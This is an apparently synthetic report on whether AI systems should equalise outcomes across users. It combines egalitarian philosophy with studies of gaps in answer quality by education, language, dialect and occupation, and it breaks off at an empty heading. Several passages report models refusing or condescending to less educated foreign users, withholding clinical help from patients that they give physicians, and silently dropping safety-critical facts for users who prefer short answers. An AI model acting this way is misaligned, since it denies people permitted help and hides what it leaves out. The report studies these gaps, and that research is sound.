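# Whether AI systems should be designed to equalise outcomes across users

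## What AI systems share out among users, and what equalising would mean

One possible design goal for AI systems is to equalise outcomes across users, which means shrinking the differences in what people end up with from the same system. The main alternative is to focus on how well each person fares in absolute terms, and to care about differences only where they affect that. Political philosophers were arguing over whether equality has value in itself long before anyone built such systems. Researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which software learns patterns from data, inherited the argument when they had to say what a "fair" model would be. Binns (2018), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, concluded that "fairness" in that field is best read as a placeholder for a variety of egalitarian ideas, and philosophers disagree about what those ideas require.

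In this report, an outcome is what a user ends up with as a result of using a system. A gap is the difference in outcome between the better-served and the worse-served users or groups.

AI systems share out different things. A chatbot gives answers of varying quality and refuses some requests, including harmless ones. A moderation classifier (software that flags posts for removal) takes down some harmless posts along with the harmful ones, and the people who wrote the harmless ones lose out. Advertising systems affect who hears about a job or a flat to rent. *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, treats targeted advertisements for job openings and credit as a way to allocate access to opportunity.

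Access to AI systems is also unequal. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two forms of the same underlying model. Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, is open to all users, while organisations working in those fields must apply for Mythos. Customers who pay double the standard rate also get their output up to two and a half times as fast.

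### The same lesson, the same chance or the same final level

Suppose a tutoring assistant teaches programming to two students, one of whom has programmed before. Equal treatment means that both get the same lesson, with the same problems in the same order. Equal opportunity means that both get the same chance to learn, which may require different lessons. Equal outcomes means that both finish at the same level, whatever teaching that requires.

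A field experiment in Taipei shows that users can receive the same treatment and benefit unequally. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a five-month Python course across ten high schools, giving every student the same course material and chatbot tutor. They randomised only the practice problems. Half the students worked through a fixed sequence from easy to hard. For the other half, an algorithm estimated each student's mastery from their code and their chats with the tutor, then used that estimate to set the difficulty of the next problem. At the end, everyone sat a written exam without any digital device. Among the 770 students in the analysis, the adaptive sequence raised scores by 0.15 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread around their average). Beginners gained 0.215 standard deviations,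 while students with prior skill gained 0.008, which is indistinguishable from zero.

So unequal treatment seems to have narrowed the gap in results, with no detectable loss in the stronger students' exam performance. This is levelling up, which means reducing a gap by improving the outcomes of the worse-off. The evidence for the narrowing is weaker than the evidence for the average gain. The p-values that Chung and colleagues report suggest that the difference between the two effects is only about one and a half times its standard error, which chance could produce fairly easily.

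The algorithm simulated many possible sequences of problems for a student and chose the one with the highest predicted performance for that student. It ignored other students' scores, so it did not aim at equality either. An assistant built for equal final levels would need a different objective, and one easy way to meet it would be to hold the stronger student back.

Equal opportunity is the hardest of the three ideas to pin down, because everything depends on which obstacles count as unfair. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity* arranges the rival conceptions on a spectrum. At the formal end, it is enough that no rule excludes anyone. Towards the substantive end, social background must not hold anyone back either, and on some accounts even a lack of inborn talent counts as an obstacle. *Relative notions of fairness* cuts the range into a narrow, a middle and a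 broad view, which fit the tutoring case well:

- On the narrow view, two students with the same score on a placement test should get the same material, and the reasons for the score are irrelevant.
- On the middle view, the designer should discount differences that come from past injustice or misfortune, so a student whose school never taught programming has a claim to extra help.
- On the broad view, the tutor is a small part of the matter, since society should arrange schooling so that people of similar ability and ambition can reach similar success.

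None of these views requires the two students to reach the same level. A student who never practises may end up behind and have no grounds to complain of unequal opportunity. Philosophers seldom explicitly defend strict equality of outcome, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry cites Ronald Dworkin's remark that there is nothing to be said for it. The entry also cites Anne Phillips as an exception. She defends equal outcomes between groups because they indicate equal opportunity between individuals. If one group keeps finishing behind, its members probably did not have the same chances.

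Whether a gap in tutoring harms the student who is behind can also depend on what the tutoring is for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Educational Opportunity* points out that schooling for the job market is a positional good, meaning that its value to one person depends on how much others have. A student who gets better at Python can still lose ground if competing applicants improve more. The gap can be harmless when students are learning for its own sake, since one person's enjoyment of a subject takes nothing from another's.

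### What to measure, and between whom

A designer who wants equal outcomes has to choose a measure, and there are three main candidates. Service quality is how correct, clear and quick the system's answers are. Results are what the user achieves with those answers, such as passing an exam or getting a job. Welfare is how well the user's life goes as a consequence.

Xu (2026), in *FairTutor*, focuses on service quality. Xu is concerned that students with premium AI services get clearer explanations and better guidance than students on free or cheap ones, and defines a measure of the quality difference between the two tiers. FairTutor sends most of the work to cheap models, has an evaluator criticise their drafts, and uses a premium model only for selected queries. It nearly closed the quality gap, reaching 97.1% of premium teaching quality while cutting the cost of serving students by 71.6%.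 A rating of the tutoring does not show whether students on the cheaper system learn as much.

The three measures diverge because people differ in what they can do with the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025) makes this point about goods in general. Someone with an illness may need more resources than a healthy person to reach the same outcome, and a right to enter a building is of little use to someone who physically cannot get in. Similarly, an AI assistant that gives everyone equally good written answers is less useful to someone who reads with difficulty. The same service can even help one person and harm another. In an example from *Relative notions of fairness*, targeted advertisements tell wealthier people about useful things to buy and steer poorer people towards payday loans, so equal exposure to advertising can benefit the two groups very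 differently.

This seems to be a reason to equalise welfare directly, since welfare is what people ultimately care about. But welfare is hard to observe, and there are objections to equalising it even if a designer could observe it perfectly. People adapt to poor prospects. A user who has learned to expect little from a chatbot may be content with bad answers, and a system that equalised contentment would keep giving them. Other people have tastes that take more resources to satisfy, and it seems unjust to give them more for that reason alone.

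The designer must also decide whose outcomes to compare. Most work on fairness in machine learning compares the average outcomes of groups, defined by sex or ethnicity for example, but equal averages can hide large inequalities within a group. Suppose everyone in one group of four users gets a benefit of 50, while in a second group of four, two people get 10 and two get 90. Both groups average 50, so a developer who checks only the averages will report perfect equality, even though half of the second group gets 80 points less than the other half.

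Equality between groups also tends to conflict with treating similar individuals alike when the groups' underlying rates differ. Binns gives the example of software that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. If men reoffend at a higher rate, requiring the software to give men and women the same proportion of favourable predictions could keep women in prison longer even though they are less likely to reoffend.

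There are still good reasons to look at groups. Race and gender have affected people's prospects in employment, housing, credit and education all at once, so a further disadvantage adds to the rest. One employer's dislike of left-handed applicants would also be arbitrary, but it would not shape anyone's life. Individual differences in ability and ambition may also roughly cancel out across large groups, which makes it harder to attribute a persistent gap between averages to those differences. Some organisations explicitly aim for group equality. *Fair Allocation with Initial Utilities* (2026) describes ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that runs mobile-phone health programmes for new mothers. It prioritises calls to mothers with low initial engagement, who often come from marginalised communities, rather than spreading calls proportionally across the population, so that different demographic groups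 end up equally engaged.

### Who would do the equalising

Developers, platforms and states could each try to narrow a gap between users. A developer can change the model, for example by training it on more text in a language it handles badly. A platform that builds on the model can change its own rules, such as when to remove a post, who sees a job vacancy, or what the free tier includes. A state can regulate developers and platforms, pay for people's access, or run its own service.

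Governments and AI companies may not have the same duties. Governments owe their citizens equal concern and respect, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on education argues, and a child who sees that other children attend better-funded public schools may conclude that the state cares less about her. States also compel children to attend school, whereas a company that sells a chatbot does not compel anyone to use it, and customers who get poor service can often go elsewhere. The entry mentions a similar argument about single-sex and religious schools, that a ban on discriminatory admissions might apply only to public institutions.

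Under the broad view of equal opportunity, taxpayers bear the cost, while under the middle view the decision maker does and may pass it on. A developer that spends more on badly served users, for example, could charge other users higher prices. Defenders of the middle view accept this, and hold that some institutions, including universities and large employers as well as ministries, ought to bear a cost to remedy injustice even if they never recover it. A private provider may therefore have a duty, though a weaker one than a state's. The case for treating the two alike grows stronger as people come to depend on a provider for work or schooling and can no longer leave.

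### Five policies and the views that rank them

A hypothetical example makes the disagreements easier to follow. A developer must choose among five policies for an assistant that serves two groups of equal size. The figures are the benefit to each member of a group, and each unit is an equal gain in welfare. The two groups are equally well off in every other respect, so the worse-served group is also the worse-off group. (In real life these can differ: a rich user may get poor service.)

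| Policy | Worse-served group | Better-served group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 40 | 100 | 60 |
| P2 | 46 | 90 | 44 |
| P3 | 52 | 80 | 28 |
| P4 | 60 | 62 | 2 |
| P5 | 55 | 55 | 0 |

In each step from P1 to P4, the worse-served group gains less than the better-served group loses. The gain and loss are 6 and 10 in each of the first two steps, and 8 and 18 in the third. P5 is the only perfectly equal policy, but moving to it from P4 leaves both groups worse off. Philosophers call this levelling down, which means reducing a gap by making the better-off worse off while making nobody better off. Moving from P1 to P5 would not be levelling down, because the worse-served group would gain 15 units.

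The main views on how to choose are these:

- Telic egalitarianism holds that it is in itself bad if some people are worse off than others.
- Deontic egalitarianism holds that inequality is objectionable only when someone acts unjustly in producing or allowing it.
- Pluralist egalitarianism treats equality as one value among several, which a designer must weigh against others such as total welfare.
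- Relational equality is the ideal that people stand to one another as equals, without domination or inferior status.
- Utilitarianism, as the term is used here, ranks policies by total welfare and prefers the greatest.
- The priority view, or prioritarianism, holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is in absolute terms.
- Maximin picks the policy under which the worst-off fare best.
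- The sufficiency view, or sufficientarianism, holds that what matters is that everyone has enough, and that having the same is beside the point.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) expresses egalitarianism, prioritarianism and other patterns of justice as mathematical constraints on a model. Its version of prioritarianism gives extra weight to the worst-off group, whereas the priority view listed above weights people by how badly off they are, regardless of how they rank against others. Maximin is closely related to John Rawls's difference principle, which permits social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged. The sufficiency view goes back to Harry Frankfurt, who proposed it from 1987 onwards as an alternative to economic equality (*Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings*, 2026).

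The figures alone are enough to apply utilitarianism or maximin, but some of the other views require more information. A deontic egalitarian has to know how the gap arose and whether anyone acted unjustly. A relational egalitarian would ask how the gap affects the two groups' standing towards each other, and a sufficientarian needs to know how much is enough.

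## How results differ between users of the same system

Researchers usually measure gaps between users of an AI assistant by comparing the quality of service they receive. They send the same question many times, change details about the apparent user, and compare the answers. A few studies instead follow people for months and record what they achieve with the assistant's help.

### Identical questions from different people

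Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put a short first-person biography before each question and varied the writer's education, English proficiency and country of origin. They used 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ. They also asked every question without a biography for comparison. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B, which are all from the first half of 2024 and long out of date.

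One experiment used pairs of biographies, for an American and for an Iranian, that were almost identical apart from education. The table gives the percentage of SciQ questions each model got right.

| Model | No biography | American, high education | American, low education | Iranian, high education | Iranian, low education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
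| Llama 3-8B | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

Claude 3 Opus scored nearly as well with the highly educated Iranian's biography as with no biography, but its score fell 26 points with the less educated Iranian's. GPT-4's scores hardly changed. Llama 3's results are hard to interpret as a penalty for disadvantage, because the model did worse for the highly educated American than for the less educated one, and its TruthfulQA scores rose with all four biographies. Perhaps any text before the question can easily disrupt a small model's answers.

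A user's country mattered less among educated users. When the biographies were adapted from those of real doctoral students, GPT-4 and Llama 3 performed essentially the same for American, Iranian and Chinese users. Claude scored about 95% on SciQ for the Americans and Chinese and about 92% for the Iranians. Even GPT-4 scored two to three points lower for less educated versions of these users. All three models did worse on TruthfulQA for non-native English speakers, and scores dropped most for users who had both poor English and little education.

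Claude 3 Opus also refused more often, but only for less educated foreigners. It declined to pick an answer 10.9% of the time for this group, compared with 3.6% with no biography, 3.0% for less educated Americans and 3.8% for highly educated foreigners. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed no such pattern. Many of Claude's refusals were condescending, and in some it cited the user's background as the reason for not answering, although it gave other users the correct answer. Refusals do not count as correct answers, so they probably account for part of Claude's drop in the table.

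The set-up is artificial. GPT-4 wrote many of the biographies after being asked for someone "very uneducated" who "speaks poor English", and few people introduce themselves to a chatbot this way. Poole-Dayan and colleagues reply that assistants with a memory feature now store such facts and use them in later chats. That seems to justify asking the question, but it does not show that the effect would be as large in real use.

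Other tests of older models found smaller differences. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026), GPT-4 and LLaMA refused nobody, whatever identity the prompt stated. Their answers averaged between 145 and 155 words for every group, and only the tone varied. OpenAI compared ChatGPT's responses to users with typically Asian, Black, Hispanic and White names and found ethnic bias in 0.1% to 1% of the responses, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT has much less gender bias than all of us*.

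### Newer models and what they remember

A user's stated identity seems to affect newer models' answers less. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) tested five inexpensive models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, on 100 everyday decisions in areas such as health, money, law and safety. Each decision had two or three critical items, which were facts that would change the decision or protect the user. In one scenario, a user with an attached garage asks where to put a petrol generator out of the rain, and a good answer has to warn about carbon monoxide. An item counted as missing only if two AI judges both failed to find it.

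When the model's memory held only the facts of the case, between 4% and 16% of answers missed a critical item, depending on the model. Cahyono then added one line saying that the user spoke English as a second language, had left school at 15, had a low income or had dyslexia. The largest effect was a rise of 8 percentage points in answers that missed a critical item, for second-language speakers using Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In 17 of the 20 pairings of model and trait, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. This does not prove that developers have fixed the problem that Poole-Dayan and colleagues found, because one line in memory is a weaker signal than a biography, and advice on generators is a different test from multiple-choice science questions.

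Stored preferences had a much larger effect. With the line "prefers short, simple answers" in memory, the share of answers that omitted something critical rose from 16% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, from 4% to 14% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and from 4% to 12% for GPT-6 Luna. Between 78% and 96% of these incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing. If people with little schooling or weak English ask for simple answers more often than others do, a model could give them worse answers even without using any information about their identity.

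Occupation can also affect results, at least in medicine. Gringras's *IatroBench* (2026) tested whether frontier models withhold clinical help. According to *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026), it presented the same clinical facts in 22 cases, once as a patient's question and once as a physician's consultation. A model would give the physician a tapering schedule, a plan for coming off a drug gradually, but refuse it to the patient. For actions like this, where clinical need conflicts with safety training, answers to laypeople included the right step 13.1 percentage points less often than answers to physicians. But in Cahyono's everyday scenarios, a note that the user worked in the relevant profession brought no benefit, so the effect may be specific to information that models treat as dangerous.

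The best models may now perform almost equally well in major languages. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) tested several models on 172 exam questions in Spanish and in English. In each language, GPT-6 Sol answered 171 correctly and GPT-6 Luna answered 168. However, a test on which a model scores 99% cannot reveal much of a difference. Spanish is also one of the best-documented languages in the world, so the result is weak evidence of how models perform in Amharic or Quechua.

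### The wording of the request

People also differ in how they phrase things. In *Prompt Privilege in Large Language Models*, Jin, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 rewrite questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, in the styles of a person with low literacy, an everyday user and an educated user. For a fourth version, they kept the original question and added reasoning instructions like those an experienced user might write. GPT-5.4-mini got 82.4% right in the low-literacy style, 82.7% in the everyday style, 82.9% in the educated style and 83.4% with the expert instructions. Only the one-point difference between the lowest and highest scores was statistically significant. It was barely so, and it was one of ten comparisons, so it could still be due to chance.

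Wording appears to matter more when the task has no single right answer. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, built a dataset called FABLE from real requests for writing help that people had typed in Chinese. They had a model translate each request into English at several levels of skill, with separate settings from 1 to 4 for content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics such as spelling. This produced 190,911 versions. They then gave a sample of 5,000 to 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

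Weak organisation and thin vocabulary in a request reappeared in the answer, though spelling and grammar mistakes did not. Users who turned to the assistant to make up for limited English therefore got answers with some of the same limits. Each one-point rise in an aspect of the request's fluency went with a rise of 0.04 to 0.14 points in the quality of the response, on a five-point scale. A model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher. At the top of that range, a two-point rise in one aspect of fluency went with a larger gain in quality than a tenfold increase in model size.

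This finding has two weaknesses. An AI judge rated the responses, and its scores correlated only moderately with those of two human raters (0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement). More importantly, the translating model had instructions to make the ideas vague at the lowest content setting. Some of the worse answers may therefore be due to vaguer requests rather than poorer English, although human checkers thought the translations mostly kept the original meaning. When Zhou and colleagues compared requests with closely matched meanings, better content, vocabulary and mechanics still helped, but better grammar went with slightly worse responses.

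A user's dialect, as distinct from their fluency, can affect whether a model refuses a request. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) tested two small open-weight models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, by asking them to complete sentence fragments from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics. Some prompts stated that the user was a Black, White or Singaporean man. Others stated no identity but phrased the instruction in African American Vernacular English or in Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. Qwen never refused. Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a man who said he was Black than one who said he was White, but it almost never refused when the instruction was in dialect.

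Haq and Saldías interpret this as a safety filter that reacts to explicit words for race. Their own breakdown suggests that any statement about the user also confused the model, and that the word "Black" made the confusion worse. Only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 refusals were outright refusals on policy grounds. Nearly all the rest were evasions such as a request for the full prompt, which is an understandable response to half a sentence. The Black biography produced 630 of these evasions, against 95 for standard English with no biography. The White and Singaporean biographies together produced another 848, so on average each of them also raised the number more than fourfold. Similarly, Cahyono found that three irrelevant lines in memory raised Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's rate of incomplete answers from 16% to 28%.

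Dialect speakers also got blunter answers. Answers about the politician Jesse Jackson Jr. mostly referred vaguely to "legal trouble" when users stated that they were Black or Singaporean, but mentioned his conviction and prison time when the prompts were in dialect. Haq and Saldías treat the blunter answers as less protected, but they were arguably more useful to a user who wanted the facts.

### What people achieve with the same help

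Users could get different results even if the system gave them all answers of the same quality. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied some 5,000 customer support agents whose company gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies during chats. The company introduced the assistant in stages rather than at random, so the study compared agents who already had it with agents who were still waiting. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more issues per hour on average. The gap between agents narrowed mainly because the least skilled and newest gained about 30%, while the best became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little.

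In a randomised trial in Kenya, by contrast, AI advice widened the gap between users. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, gave some of 640 small-business owners a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp and the others a standard business guide. On average, the adviser made no detectable difference to revenue and profit. But owners whose businesses were already doing well gained roughly 15% to 20%, while those who were struggling did around 10% worse than they would have done without it.

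The most likely explanation for the difference is how much the user had to contribute. The support assistant had learned from past conversations what successful agents say, and it suggested those replies when new agents needed them. Experienced agents already knew most of this. The Kenyan adviser answered open-ended questions about running a business, and the owner had to decide what to ask, which suggestions suited the shop, and how to carry them out. Help narrows a gap when it replaces a skill that weaker users lack, and it tends to widen the gap when people need that skill to use the help well. The Taipei programming course fits this account. Its algorithm chose the next problem, so beginners did not have to know what to practise, and nearly all the measurable gain went to them.

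Bad answers probably hurt weaker users more for the same reason. Cahyono had GPT-6 Luna play a user, read the assistants' answers and state a plan. Between 20% and 23% of its plans were harmful or uninformed, whether or not the answers were missing critical facts, because the model filled the gaps from its own knowledge. A person who already knows about carbon monoxide can do the same, but someone who doesn't has only the answer to rely on.

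### Where the gaps come from and what it costs to close them

Some of the differences begin in the training data. Haq and Saldías cite a finding by Deas and colleagues that African American Language makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets, partly because automatic filters for quality and toxicity remove much of it. Human ratings also contribute. After initial training, developers adjust a model using people's judgements of its answers, and Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, point out that these judgements shape the values the model learns. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that raters who know little about a topic reward answers that confirm what they already believe, and that a model may therefore learn to give less accurate answers to people who seem uneducated.

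Better data for a neglected group costs the developer money but need not make the system worse for other users. Other users lose out only if the training budget is fixed and the new text displaces data they relied on. GPT-6 Sol scored equally well in Spanish and English, which suggests that a capable model can serve speakers of both languages well, at least on exam questions.

Guesses about who the user is are harder to deal with, because they help some people and mislead others. *FinPerMA* (2026), a test of how well AI agents remember a user's financial situation and preferences, included users who fit a familiar type and users who did not. Every model scored between 4.5 and 11.2 points lower for those who did not fit. The models apparently relied on the stereotype when it conflicted with what the user had told them. Training them to give more weight to evidence about the individual would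 help atypical users with little harm to anyone. Banning such guesses entirely might lead to worse advice for typical users who had said too little about themselves.

In IatroBench, physicians get fuller answers than patients. A developer could close this gap by giving patients the fuller answer too, which would not affect physicians. This might harm patients who misuse the information, and perhaps third parties. But anyone can claim to be a doctor, so withholding the fuller answer probably does little to stop a determined person and mainly affects users who describe themselves honestly. Giving physicians the thinner answer would also close the gap, but this would be levelling down, because it would make physicians worse off without helping patients.

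Wording is the easiest cause to fix. Jin and colleagues added a step in which a model rewrites each question in clear clinical language before GPT-5.4-mini answers it. For example, "3 HIV medicines" became "three-drug antiretroviral regimen". Accuracy rose by 1.0 point for the low-literacy style, 1.1 for the everyday style, 0.7 for the educated style and 0.5 for the expert style. The gap between the lowest and highest scores halved, to half a point. These differences are small enough that chance could play a large part, and the rewriting step adds delay and may change what the user meant. Still, if the result holds up on other tasks, this is about as close as a designer is likely to get to improving results for the worst-served users without making them worse for anyone else.

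Designers have the least control over users' skill and circumstances. An AI business adviser that asked more questions before recommending anything, or suggested one small step at a time, might have helped the struggling owners in Kenya without harming the successful ones. It could not have given the struggling owners savings or better customers. Gaps with such causes are mostly for schools and governments to address.

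### When different answers are the right ones

Some differences between answers help users. A child and an engineer who ask how a bridge stays up should get different explanations, because giving both the same one would leave at least one of them worse off. A measured difference therefore does not by itself show that anyone was served poorly.

In *Compounding Disadvantage*, Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-4o, explain mathematics and science problems to invented students. The Indian profiles listed details such as caste, income, type of college and the language of the student's schooling, while the American ones included race, income and type of school. The researchers scored the explanations with standard readability formulas, which estimate the school grade a reader needs to follow a text. Explanations for the most privileged and most marginalised profiles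 differed by 2.55 grade levels. Low income led to simpler explanations in every model and in both countries. In India, the most complex explanations all went to students from English-medium schools. Most models also wrote more simply for disabled students.

Gupta and colleagues found that models gave low-income and lower-caste students at the Indian Institutes of Technology explanations about 0.9 grade levels simpler than those they gave privileged classmates. These grade levels come from formulas that measure how difficult the prose is. An easier explanation can be just as correct and may teach more, so the gap doesn't show that the marginalised students learned less. The better objection is that the models simplified according to income and caste. Admission to one of these institutes is strong evidence of ability, and income and caste add nothing that would justify the difference. The Taipei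 tutor also adapted to its students, but it relied on their code and conversations, so a low-income student who wrote good programs would have moved on to harder problems.

An explicit request justifies a different answer better than a guess about the user does. Giving a long technical answer to a user who asked for a simple explanation, for the sake of equal treatment, would ignore the request. But Cahyono's results show that a request does not justify every omission, because a person who asks for a shorter answer has not asked the model to leave out warnings. Brevity did not require the omissions either. In the generator scenario, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite included the safe distance from the house in a 23-word answer. In another scenario, the user was buying a house near a river, and the model's memory described the user as anxious and bad with numbers. DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning contained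 the instruction "Avoid numbers, just types", and its answer left out that flood cover usually starts only after 30 days.

Short answers can also take a decision away from the user. Twenty of Cahyono's scenarios depended on the user's own priorities, such as whether to take the train or fly to Edinburgh with small children. With neutral memory, the models almost never picked an option without laying out the trade-off. With a stored preference for short answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite picked one without laying out the trade-off 38% of the time, and DeepSeek V4 Pro 33%.

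Cahyono tested two remedies in a condition where memory described an anxious user who liked short answers and the user also asked the model to keep things simple. The first instructed the model never to leave out anything that could change the decision, and to mention when details were missing. The models then mostly noted gaps without filling them. The second had the model list what the user had to know, based only on the question and the facts of the case, and then write a simple answer that had to include those points. This required one extra call to the model and reduced the share of answers with a critical omission from 47% to 19% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and from 26% to 17% for GPT-6 Luna. For all five models, the share stayed above the level for users with no such preferences in memory.

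## Whether inequality between users is bad in itself

Inequality is intrinsically bad if it is bad in itself, and instrumentally bad if it is bad because of its effects. In *Equality and Priority*, Parfit (1997) notes that inequality can cause conflict, damage the self-respect of the worst-off, and put some people in the power of others. Someone who objects to inequality only because of such effects would not object to a gap between users that had none of them, but someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself would.

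Many arguments that sound egalitarian are only about effects. Temkin (2001), in *Inequality*, gives the example of people who favour redistribution because it reduces suffering. They would see no reason to prefer redistribution to a policy that helped the worse-off just as much and gave the better-off an equal or larger gain. Suppose an upgrade makes an assistant 10 points more accurate in Amharic and 20 points more accurate in English. A developer who worries only that Amharic speakers get bad medical advice has no reason to object, while one who thinks the gap is bad in itself may still release the upgrade but will see the wider gap as a drawback.

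### Telic and deontic egalitarianism

Telic egalitarians believe that inequality is bad in itself. Parfit calls this belief the Principle of Equality. It cannot be all they believe, because it gives no reason to prefer a world where everyone is equally well off to one where everyone is equally badly off. So they also value something else, such as total welfare, and weigh it against equality.

Parfit illustrates the weighing with three outcomes: everyone at 150, half at 199 and half at 200, or half at 101 and half at 200. Most pluralists would rank the 199/200 outcome first, since its average is almost 50 points above 150 and the gap is only one point. They would rank the 101/200 outcome last, since its average is only half a point above 150 and the gap is 99. If the worse-off half were at 130, the comparison with everyone at 150 would be much harder, and Parfit thinks it may have no exact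 answer.

Telic egalitarianism is about how well off people are, so it applies to service quality only indirectly. If rich users got slightly worse answers than poor users but were still far better off overall, a telic egalitarian would have no reason to close that gap and might have a reason to leave it. The view therefore supports equal service only where the badly served are also badly off.

Deontic egalitarians object only to injustice, usually of a comparative kind. If a distributor gives certain goods to some people, fairness may require giving the same goods to everyone. A chatbot provider that knowingly gave all its users false answers would wrong them all, but none could complain of unfairness relative to the others.

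The two kinds of egalitarian disagree about which inequalities matter. To a telic egalitarian, it makes no difference whether people live in the same community, or whether they are unequal in income, health or something else. Many deontic egalitarians care only about inequality within a community, or among people who co-operate. Parfit points out that this restriction is immensely important because the greatest inequalities are global. The restriction might exclude someone whose language a company has never supported and who has never been its customer.

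A telic egalitarian thinks an inequality is equally bad however it arose, while a deontic egalitarian may object only to inequalities that result from people's acts, or only to intentional ones. Most of the gaps in service quality that researchers have measured seem unintended. A deontic egalitarian who objects only to intentional inequality would not object to them, but one who also objects to negligence might.

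Telic and deontic egalitarians disagree most clearly about inequality that nobody can prevent. John Rawls, whom Parfit quotes, wrote that if a situation is unalterable, "the question of justice does not arise". Suppose a language has so little written text that no known method could make a model good at it. A telic egalitarian can still think it bad that its speakers are worse off as a result, but a deontic egalitarian would see nothing unjust, at least until someone finds a method that works and developers decline to use it.

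### The Divided World

Parfit devised a case in which inequality has no effects. In the Divided World, each half of the world's population is unaware that the other exists, perhaps because nobody has yet crossed the Atlantic. Parfit compares a state in which half the people have a well-being of 100 and half have 200 with one in which everyone has 145.

The unequal state has the higher average, 150 against 145, so a utilitarian must prefer it. Someone who prefers the equal state cannot appeal to conflict, envy or domination, since the two halves have no contact. Nor can they appeal to injustice, because nobody deliberately produced or maintained the inequality. A telic egalitarian can explain the preference by saying that the inequality is bad in itself, and bad enough to outweigh the five-point gain in average welfare.

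However, Parfit points out another explanation for preferring the equal state. Moving from the unequal state to the equal one gives 45 points to each person at 100 and takes 55 from each person at 200. On the priority view, the smaller gain can matter more than the larger loss because it goes to people who are worse off in absolute terms. So the Divided World rules out injustice and the effects of inequality as reasons to prefer the equal state, but that preference does not prove that equality has intrinsic value.

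The philosopher Richard Norman doubted that we can learn anything from the case. In a reply that Parfit quotes, Norman said he did not know which state was worse. He argued that we make judgements about equality in a social context, and that once we abstract from it, "it is no longer clear how to answer" the question. Parfit replied that we can judge such cases, since the unequal state is clearly better than one with half at 100 and half at 50, and clearly worse than one with everyone at 200.

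This reply seems too quick, because in both comparisons one state is better for some people and worse for nobody. We can therefore rank the states without comparing the two halves with each other. Norman could accept both rankings and still doubt that a gap between strangers means anything.

Suppose a farmer in Ethiopia gets worse answers than an accountant in Leeds does from the same chatbot, and neither knows that the other exists. This resembles a small Divided World, except that the two share a provider, which chose the training data, decided which languages to test, and could have acted otherwise. If the gap seems objectionable, that may be because of what the provider did or failed to do.

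One way to check is to suppose that the farmer and the accountant use assistants from two separate companies instead of a shared provider, and that each company has done its best for its own customers and cannot serve the other's. If the gap still seems just as bad, that intuition supports either telic egalitarianism or the priority view. I suspect most people would object less, though nobody seems to have tested this.

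### Temkin's argument from fairness

Larry Temkin, the best-known defender of telic egalitarianism, thinks inequality is bad because it is unfair. A child who gets one sweet while another gets two will immediately protest, and Temkin takes this as a sign that concern about equality is part of a wider concern about fairness, specifically the part about how people fare relative to others who are no more deserving.

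The sweets are a poor test of the telic view, because an adult handed them out and a deontic egalitarian can blame the adult. In *Illuminating Egalitarianism*, Temkin (2014) gives a better example, in which nobody distributes anything. Two sisters have excellent lives, but Andrea's is slightly better through sheer luck. She even finds a twenty-dollar bill on every weekly walk, while Becky never finds one. Becky doesn't know about the money and would not be envious if she did. If another bill floated towards Andrea, Temkin would want the wind to blow it to Becky instead.

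A prioritarian would also want Becky to have the money, since she is worse off. To separate the two views, Temkin imagines a spaceship crew who could divert a mineral-rich asteroid to a planet whose people would benefit from it. He compares two cases in which these people are equally well off in absolute terms. Luck has made them much better off than everyone else in the universe in the first case, and much worse off in the second. A prioritarian has to say that the crew have equally strong reasons to help in both. Temkin thinks the reasons are stronger in the second case, and reports that many people agree. But he does not offer this as a proof, and some philosophers insist that only people's absolute level of well-being matters.

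Critics often accuse egalitarians of envy. Temkin (2003), in *Egalitarianism Defended*, replies that people today can condemn the inequality between past clan leaders and their followers while knowing that they themselves are much better off than any clan leader was. In *Equality as Comparative Fairness*, he takes up another objection, that egalitarianism is really about fairness or desert rather than equality. He treats equality and comparative fairness as a single concern. By "bad in itself" he means bad apart from any further effects, and he holds that deserved inequalities are not bad at all.

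### Carelessness and a second language

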